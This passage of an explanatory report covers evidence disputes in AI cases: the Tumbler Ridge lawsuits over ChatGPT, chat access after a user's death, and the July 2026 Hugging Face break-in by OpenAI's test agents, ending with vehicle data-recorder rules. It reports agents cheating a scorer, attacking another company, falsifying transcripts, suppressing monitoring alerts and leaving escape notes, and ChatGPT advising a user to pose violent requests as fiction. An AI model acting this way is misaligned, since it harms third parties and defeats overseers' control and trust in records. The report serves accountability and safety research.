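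Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI says she evaded the systems meant to stop banned users from returning, and that it discovered the account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) announced her name. OpenAI then shared the account with the police, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The police also had her devices and were reviewing their contents (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

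Gebala's parents first sued in March, a month after the shooting, and other families followed in April and September. British Columbia's government sued in October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police.

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. In a 7 December motion to dismiss the cases, it told the court that it isn't like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If the judge agrees, the failure-to-warn claim could be dismissed before the plaintiffs get OpenAI's internal records. The families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter, and that claim depends more on what ChatGPT wrote to her.

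### OpenAI's request to seal the chats

Records from discovery can stay private, but the public can usually read those filed with the court unless a judge seals them. The plaintiffs wanted to quote the chats in their amended complaints and in briefs opposing OpenAI's attempt to have the cases heard outside the United States. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the chats secret.

That second dispute also affects what evidence the plaintiffs can gather. If the cases moved to British Columbia, they could normally question only one company representative before trial, whereas in the United States they could question several of the people who discussed the account.

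On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco refused to seal the chats as a whole. She found none of OpenAI's three reasons sufficient, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI's first argument for secrecy was that it would protect the RCMP's continuing investigation. Publishing evidence can harm an investigation, for example by letting witnesses adjust their accounts. But the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it.

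OpenAI also referred to British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the reference vague and noted that in more than a month nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. Much of the material was already public. Mother Jones, an American magazine, had published some of the chats in September and November. The September article did not describe its sources, so readers could not check it, but the leak still weakened OpenAI's case for secrecy.

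### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

OpenAI's third reason was the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986. It forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public to knowingly disclose what the messages say. The main exceptions let a company disclose them if:

- the sender or the intended recipient consents;
- the authorities have a warrant or another order that the Act recognises;
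- the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it to tell the authorities at once;
- it has to do so to run the service or protect its own rights or property.

The Stored Communications Act lists the situations in which a company may disclose the contents of users' messages. A subpoena in a private lawsuit isn't on the list, and courts have generally held that a company can't hand over messages in response to one. If the Act covers ChatGPT, a victim's family would need consent from the user, or from someone who can act for the user, to get the chats from OpenAI. The Act doesn't restrict what people do with copies on their own phones.

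The Act also would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting an emergency in June 2025. Its emergency exception defines the authorities as American ones, so a warning meant for the RCMP might have had to go through the FBI. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Police found that Zhou had also sent her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats.

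The Act was written for email and rented computer storage, and it may not cover chatbots. An email provider passes messages between other people, but someone who types into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own system. That arguably makes OpenAI the recipient, which would let it consent to disclosure itself. The Act also protects files that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company is not allowed to look at them for other purposes. OpenAI staff review flagged chats, so that protection is hard to claim.

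There's also a good argument for applying the Act to ChatGPT. People keep things there that they would once have kept in email. If the Act doesn't apply, it wouldn't stop OpenAI from voluntarily giving their chats to anyone, including the police, and users would have to rely on the company's privacy policy and other laws.

According to Bot Mutiny, Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown either that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that OpenAI couldn't consent to the disclosure. She left the question open, so a company with a better-developed argument could still persuade another judge.

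### What became public on 8 December

Corley allowed the parties to redact specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases.

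The redactions are sensible, since nobody should publish instructions for making a weapon to show that a chatbot gave them. But they mean that only the parties and the judge, not the public, can fully assess how much practical help ChatGPT provided.

The plaintiffs' filings became public on 8 December, as ordered. One is an amended complaint from Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. In it, he says Van Rootselaar repeatedly had ChatGPT write stories in which she committed gun violence, including a mass shooting in a mall (The Canadian Press, *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*, 2026). The filings also describe advice that ChatGPT gave her on the day of the attack (Owen, *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*, 2026).

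These are still the plaintiffs' selections. The complete logs are an exhibit to British Columbia's complaint. Corley gave the parties 14 days from her order to propose what should stay sealed. She also rejected as moot a request from Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, to unseal records.

### Who can get a dead user's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father found the conversations when he looked through Adam's phone for an explanation. Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025 and describes it as the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. The family could quote long, dated exchanges before OpenAI had produced any documents.

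Suzanne Adams's estate had much less. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of his ChatGPT conversations online, and in some of them the chatbot encouraged his belief that people, including his mother, were plotting against him. The estate sued OpenAI in December 2025 and said the company had refused to give it the full chats. The chats Soelberg had posted included no discussion of killing her.

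| | Raine | Adams | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to sue | The user's parents | The victim's estate | An injured girl's parents |
| Source of the chats at that point | His phone | Videos the killer had posted | Apparently few or no chats |
| What they could best allege | What ChatGPT wrote, month by month | That ChatGPT fed delusions about the victim | That OpenAI knew of the danger and told nobody |
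| Biggest gap | What OpenAI knew | The final days before the killing | What ChatGPT had written |

These differences matter because a US complaint must allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, often before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendant's records. The Raines could describe a pattern in ChatGPT's behaviour and tie it to specific dates. The Adams estate could show that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusions in the conversations he posted, but had to infer what happened in the others. In Tumbler Ridge, the early complaints focused on the banned account. By December, Stacey's 90-page complaint could set out the conversations in detail.

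A dead user's executor can ask the company for the chats. Nearly every US state has a version of a model law on digital property that lets an executor get the contents of a dead person's messages if that person consented or a court orders it. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that executors can give the consent that the Stored Communications Act requires. But under that Act, consent allows the company to disclose the messages without requiring it to.

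This helps a family like the Raines more than it helps victims of violence. Adams's estate doesn't represent Soelberg's, and the Tumbler Ridge families have no authority over the shooter's accounts. When one family member kills another, the two estates may even have different interests.

"Many families don't realize they can access their loved one's AI chat logs," Edelson PC writes on a page seeking clients. They can if they are able to unlock the phone. Otherwise they may have little time, because OpenAI erases deleted chats on a 30-day schedule. If someone deleted a conversation the day before dying, a lawyer would have about four weeks to ask the company to preserve it.

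The newspapers' lawsuit may have inadvertently helped preserve evidence in these cases. Judge Wang's preservation order applied from May to September 2025, so OpenAI should have kept any ordinary ChatGPT conversations that Soelberg deleted that summer, as well as Van Rootselaar's chats from around the time of her ban. The order doesn't give anyone else a right to see them.

Companies can also use chats against a plaintiff. TechSpot reported that defense lawyers in a social media addiction case obtained a teenager's ChatGPT history, including a conversation about a possible million-dollar settlement. His lawyers said the messages had no effect on the outcome.

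### Quoting the chats selectively

The Raine family said in its complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the family had quoted selected portions of his chats. The company filed the full transcripts under seal.

Both counts come from the same conversations, and both can be right. Some of ChatGPT's mentions of suicide were probably in messages urging him to get help. And 100 referrals to a helpline are little evidence of what the chatbot wrote in between.

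OpenAI's objection that selective quotation is misleading was fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's refusal to provide the rest of the chats in the Adams case. OpenAI may have had a legal reason for refusing, and the refusal alone doesn't show that the missing chats were damaging.

The same dispute has arisen in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs emphasise the violent stories that ChatGPT wrote.

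The figure of 1,800 refusals is hard to interpret without the total number of requests. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to describe a shooting, the user asks again and calls it fiction, and ChatGPT writes the story. The log then contains one refusal and one violent story. If this happened 1,800 times, both sides could give accurate counts and draw opposite conclusions. This is plausible because Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to present such scenarios as fictional or hypothetical.

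A better measure would record, for each request, whether she eventually got what she asked for. Anyone with the complete logs could do this, but people would disagree about borderline cases, so both sides should publish their counting rules.

The refusals could hurt OpenAI in another way. If its system rejected more than 1,800 of her prompts as unacceptable, a jury might wonder why OpenAI did nothing more than ban her. OpenAI could reply that refusals are automatic and don't mean that any employee saw the prompts.

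OpenAI also disputes that its autumn 2025 updates made violent content easier to get. It says Van Rootselaar complained about the newer versions, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. This is some evidence that the safeguards worked. But if she did switch, another developer may hold conversations from the months before the attack, and a complete ChatGPT log would not include them.

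### Flags and review records

A large part of the negligence claim in Tumbler Ridge concerns what the company's employees knew. Chat logs don't show this, so the plaintiffs need records that were never on the shooter's phone.

| Internal record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Automated alerts on both accounts, with times | Did OpenAI's software notice the second account before the shooting? |
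| Reviewers' notes and their messages to managers | Did staff recommend calling the police, and who decided against it? |
| The rules for police referrals in June 2025 | Did the decision follow the company's own policy? |
| Sign-up details, such as email, telephone number and device | Could OpenAI have recognised a banned user? |

OpenAI's statement about the second account shows why the alerts matter. The company says it discovered the account after the police named the shooter. Perhaps nothing in the account had caused concern, or the software may have flagged the chats, perhaps more than once, without anyone realising they came from a person OpenAI had already banned. Either would make OpenAI look careless, but for different reasons.

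Adam Raine's family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI offers a version of this software to outside developers, so anyone with the full text of a conversation can get scores for it. But only OpenAI's records can show which alerts went off while Adam was alive and whether anyone read them.

The plaintiffs in Tumbler Ridge know about OpenAI's internal debate largely because The Wall Street Journal reported it soon after the shooting. Bot Mutiny, citing press reports, says that staff debated calling the police and decided against it, while the complaints say the company's leaders overruled the staff. The messages from June 2025 would probably show which account is right, but OpenAI may be able to withhold some of them as privileged if they passed through its lawyers.

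OpenAI made a damaging statement in a letter to Canada's government two weeks after the shooting. According to Newsday (2026), the company listed changes it was making and said it would have told the police about the account if those changes had been in place. The letter may matter less in court than it did in the press, because US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence. Plaintiffs may still use them to show that an improvement was feasible, if the company disputes that.

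Outsiders also can't tell how unusual the decision was. According to its transparency data, OpenAI disclosed information from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. But TechSpot reports that the company has not said how often it contacts the police on its own initiative. A jury deciding whether a reasonable company would have reported this account would want to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had reported and how many it had only banned.

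### When the company goes bankrupt

All of this assumes the company still exists. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.AI's saleable assets included its users' chats. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the states' objection. They had good reason to object, because people had told these chatbots intimate things without expecting a bankruptcy court to auction them. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal data, US law allows the company to sell that data in bankruptcy only after the court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman and held a hearing.

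In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Leaving the children's data out of the sale protects their privacy but puts evidence at risk. The deaths that led to lawsuits were of minors, so the most important chats would stay with a bankrupt company that has sold its platform. It would have little money to store them and perhaps soon no engineers who could retrieve them. The company's duty to preserve evidence continues in bankruptcy, but a penalty would do little to deter a company that can't pay it.

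Deleting the data would address the privacy concern but destroy the evidence. Giving an encrypted copy to a neutral custodian would be safer. The custodian could release a particular child's chats to the family or under a court order. The copy would have to include the safety flags and the versions of the model the child used.

Older users' chats pose a different problem, because the buyer would hold the evidence without being a defendant. A buyer in this kind of sale normally takes the assets "free and clear" of claims against the seller, so anyone with an unresolved claim has to seek payment from the bankrupt company's remaining funds. Claimants would have to subpoena the chats from the buyer, which could make the same Stored Communications Act objection that OpenAI made in San Francisco. The judge could avoid this by approving the sale only if the buyer agrees to preserve the records and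 give claimants access.

If a hospital in bankruptcy can't afford to store patient records, the law requires the trustee to publish a notice, try to contact the patients and generally keep the records for a year before destroying them. No equivalent rule covers chat logs, so a family that wants a child's conversations has to ask the bankruptcy court to protect them before the company runs out of money.

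## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Like Adam Raine's family, Hugging Face had some of the evidence, because the agents left traces of what they did. OpenAI had the rest, but took days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July some of them, mostly ones with impossible exercises, began exchanging messages through a shared software store,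 according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, using a language model that sorts through its security alerts. On 16 July, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model the system used. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

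The company later put the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It rebuilt them from "the agent's logs on a code sandbox", according to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A code sandbox is a rented environment for running programs. METR reports that the agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and this was probably the same one. If so, much of Hugging Face's evidence came from logs that the attackers had left in a sandbox rented by a third party.

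Hugging Face also had trouble finding an AI model to analyse the logs. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. METR later had the same problem and had to ask OpenAI, the company it was investigating, to switch the filters off.

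The reconstruction showed what the agents did but not what they wrote while deciding to do it. On 29 July Fortune (2026) concluded from Hugging Face's report that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found from OpenAI's model traces that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group.

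Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR concluded from the traces that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their exercises had no legitimate solution. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would have left most of the agents' motive in place.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker all along, but at first nobody there connected them to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an attack on its own software store and linked it to its cybersecurity tests. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face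 replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

That was a week after the last action Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI then invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August, so they spent six days on its premises in total.

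OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts that METR saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models were involved?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour? (OpenAI asked METR to add this one.)

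OpenAI had said at a security conference in August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded both subjects. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. METR could therefore describe how the attack happened but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

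The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

METR couldn't run the main model used in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, and it probably preserved the model for a later investigation. But METR couldn't replay the failure to test which conditions had caused it, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

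The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which an ordinary server log would have contained. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 and, 20 steps later, that it was 15:00, METR would place the fifth step at 14:15. That estimate would be wrong if one of the steps took 40 minutes. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions to check the method, and METR found its estimates accurate in most cases.

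### How more transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI supplied the evidence in stages, and METR's understanding changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of METR's findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions, because METR didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | A clearer view of the agents' reasoning, but doubt about how sophisticated their coordination was |
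| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A connected account of the group projects that led to the attack, and the discovery of falsified records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To find out what this search had missed, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them, or 20%. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

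How OpenAI selected the first transcripts probably mattered as much as their number. METR eventually concluded that the attack had grown out of a larger effort to cheat the scorer, involving hundreds of agents working on different exercises. A search for signs of the attack would tend to miss the earlier stages of that effort. On its third visit, METR also realized that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the projects, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

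METR nearly had to publish without the wider set. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a detailed request for more data, but offered to publish with what it had if the report could state the limitations. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full request would take too long. In its next draft, METR warned that it was missing most of the agents' activity and might have missed important events. Five days after receiving the draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back to see a more complete set. METR had no legal power to demand the transcripts, but a published warning that most of the evidence was missing would have made OpenAI look bad.

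For the final set, METR repeated the test and found the responsible agent for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95% confidence interval starts just under 95%.

This test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. But OpenAI had supplied both, so the test was better suited to detecting a poor selection than deliberate concealment. Hugging Face's records provided a partial outside check. METR dates the first successful exploit to early on 11 July and the end of the attack to 13 July, which fits the two and a half days that Hugging Face says the agents spent in its systems.

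### Records that the agents could alter

METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it noticed were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out others that the agents had hidden better. In the car and chatbot cases, outsiders worried that a company might alter the evidence. OpenAI's investigators also had to worry that the agents they were investigating had altered it.

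The message board raised a similar problem. OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents had been active on it the day before and had administrator access to the machines that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and it thinks significant changes are unlikely. But it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. If OpenAI had noticed the attack sooner and copied the board on 13 July, there would be less doubt about the copy.

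Exposing the false entries would have required a recorder that the agents couldn't reach, like the ones Dai and colleagues used. A hash chain would not have exposed them. On 6 October, METR recommended that developers treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, according to its list of publications. Early that month, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company, not just in tests, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

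Ordinary technical faults also left gaps in the evidence. Some agents' computing environments reset during the attack, which erased records of recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

Agents also communicated in places that neither dataset covered. According to a letter to OpenAI from US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had posted there for weeks. METR's estimate that other channels carried only a small share of the messages about the attack could still be right, because it covers a few days and one target. But outsiders could find the posts only because the agents had left them on a public site.

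### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

These agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

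METR says it can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific case of this. Checking a sample with another developer's model would have reduced the risk, but METR would presumably have needed OpenAI's permission to use one.

METR used AI agents to run 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. Time was short, and METR says it couldn't read or use much of the output from three of the searches, including one that looked for OpenAI's agents evading security checks. METR reports that OpenAI's agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have missed relevant passages or not reported them.

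### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. It also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

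METR was able to state at the top of the report that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. This gives readers METR's judgment of material they can't see.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. In a footnote to the report, it says that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

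Critics argue that an investigation on such terms should not be called independent, and that OpenAI took credit for openness while choosing what outsiders could examine. Some want investigators to have powers like the NTSB's. Blumenthal accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability". METR thinks the inquiry set a strong precedent, and notes that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way.

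The findings are too embarrassing for OpenAI to have dictated them, and without the inquiry the public would know far less about why the agents attacked. But OpenAI controlled the scope, which kept out the questions most likely to show that its staff were at fault, such as whether they had ignored earlier warnings.

METR had asked for much more access in a proposal it published on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR wanted for a thorough investigation.

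| What METR proposed | What it got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, after three visits |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
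| Retraining without parts of the data, for the deepest investigations | Nothing |
| Judging whether the planned fixes would work | Nothing; out of scope |

According to the proposal, a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR's inquiry was a fairly good example of the narrower kind. It would be a poor substitute for a full investigation, which would have to explain how training had produced agents willing to do this.

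Inviting outsiders to investigate can also improve a company's own search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access by its models and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that its search had missed. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January 2026, before METR had read anything.

METR's fear of losing invitations has not come true so far, at least with OpenAI. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which it ran with a Redwood employee. The test found several new weaknesses. This is limited evidence, though, because it comes from one company, which was under heavy public pressure and had reason to look cooperative.

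Future investigators may also have less evidence to examine. Blumenthal writes that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" than earlier models when it released Astra on 3 September. He says safety researchers, including some who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, have warned that technical changes in Astra could make the same kind of investigation harder. He asked OpenAI to say by 24 September whether it had denied METR or Redwood any information. Another senator, Josh Hawley, sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Neither letter was a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

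### What the attorneys general want

State attorneys general can go further than METR or a senator writing a letter because they can issue subpoenas and sue. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. They warned that failing to preserve them could lead to penalties for spoliation if anyone sued.

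The states' letter asked OpenAI to keep records, not hand them over, but it covered much of what METR's terms excluded. It listed records of earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, staff complaints about testing, and the company's internal investigation. It also listed notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls. The letter set no start date for any of these categories.

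OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence probably began before the letter. By 20 July it knew that its agents had broken into another company, which had reported the crime, so a lawsuit was easy to foresee. The letter makes it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't know which records would matter, but it can't restore records of activity that the agents' environments had already erased.

Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on 20 August. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, all materials on the unreleased model, and the identity of every account and computer system involved. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must name whoever destroyed it and explain when, how and why. The state also wants complete documents, with redactions only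 for legal privilege, so OpenAI cannot make trade-secret cuts like those it made to METR's report unless it negotiates an exception or persuades a court.

The subpoena suits emails better than model traces. By default, Alabama wants documents as images of letter-size pages with searchable text. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would fill roughly 3.7 million pages at about 700 tokens a page. The state could agree to another format, but its consumer protection office would still need AI to read the transcripts and would face the same risk of errors that METR did.

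The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that one of the state's requests asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no limit on dates. These people may be the best witnesses to what the company knew. But the request could do harm, because it requires OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics, and employees who expect to be on it may keep quiet next time. Alabama had also signed the August letter, which demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. The state could have asked for the complaints first and sought names only where it needed a witness. OpenAI had until 14 September to respond.

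California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may use different definitions, and what counts as an incident is also a question under California's reporting law for AI developers. METR could not have found such a discrepancy, because its terms excluded any wider pattern of incidents.

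OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The company said it had been transparent since the break-in and cited the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Boone.

The lawsuit asks for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. California can now use discovery to request the list behind each count of incidents, the internal messages about those incidents and the transcripts themselves, so it doesn't need to ask for records as a remedy. OpenAI will probably seek a protective order for its trade secrets, which could keep the material it cut from METR's report out of public view.

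## Data recorder and crash reporting rules for vehicles

The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR lacked times for individual actions. A car's event data recorder can't omit times, because a US regulation (49 CFR Part 563) sets what it must store and how often. However, the recorder predates automated driving. Carmakers must also report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but the public sees only part of those reports.

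### What a US recorder must store

Part 563, which dates from 2006, doesn't require cars to have a recorder, but any recorder a carmaker installs must meet the standard. A road safety group gave NHTSA an estimate that over 99% of vehicles have one.

The recorder keeps overwriting a few seconds of data in temporary memory. It saves them when an airbag deploys, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. The saved record must include:

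- speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, in the seconds before the crash;
- the change in the car's speed during the crash, 100 times a second;
- whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the front airbags deployed.

If the car also records steering or anti-lock braking, Part 563 sets the format for those too.

The trigger works better for collisions between cars than for collisions with people. A car weighing 1,800 kg that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 mph slows by only about 1 mph from the impact, so the recorder may save nothing unless an airbag deploys.

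Under the original rule, the recorder stores five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data, with two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second. The table shows the difference at 62 mph (27.7 metres a second), the speed of George McGee's Tesla in Key Largo.

| | Original rule | 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 27.7 × 5 = 139 metres | 27.7 × 20 = 554 metres |
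| Distance between readings | 27.7 ÷ 2 = 14 metres | 27.7 ÷ 10 = 2.8 metres |
| Readings of each measurement | About 10 | About 200 |

McGee could have seen the junction from at least 305 metres away. A five-second record would begin less than half that distance from the impact, so it couldn't show what he did when the junction first came into view, but a 20-second record probably could.

More frequent readings also catch brief actions. A recorder that takes a reading every half second has a 40% chance of missing a 0.3-second tap on the brake. At ten readings a second, it would catch the tap.

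Investigators can use the readings to follow changes in speed closely, but may struggle to match a reading to a particular spot on the road. Part 563 allows a reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any time between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. At 62 mph, a car covers about 30 metres in that time.

Congress told NHTSA in 2015 to set a suitable recording period, and the 2024 amendment was to apply to new vehicles from September 2027. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed compliance. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

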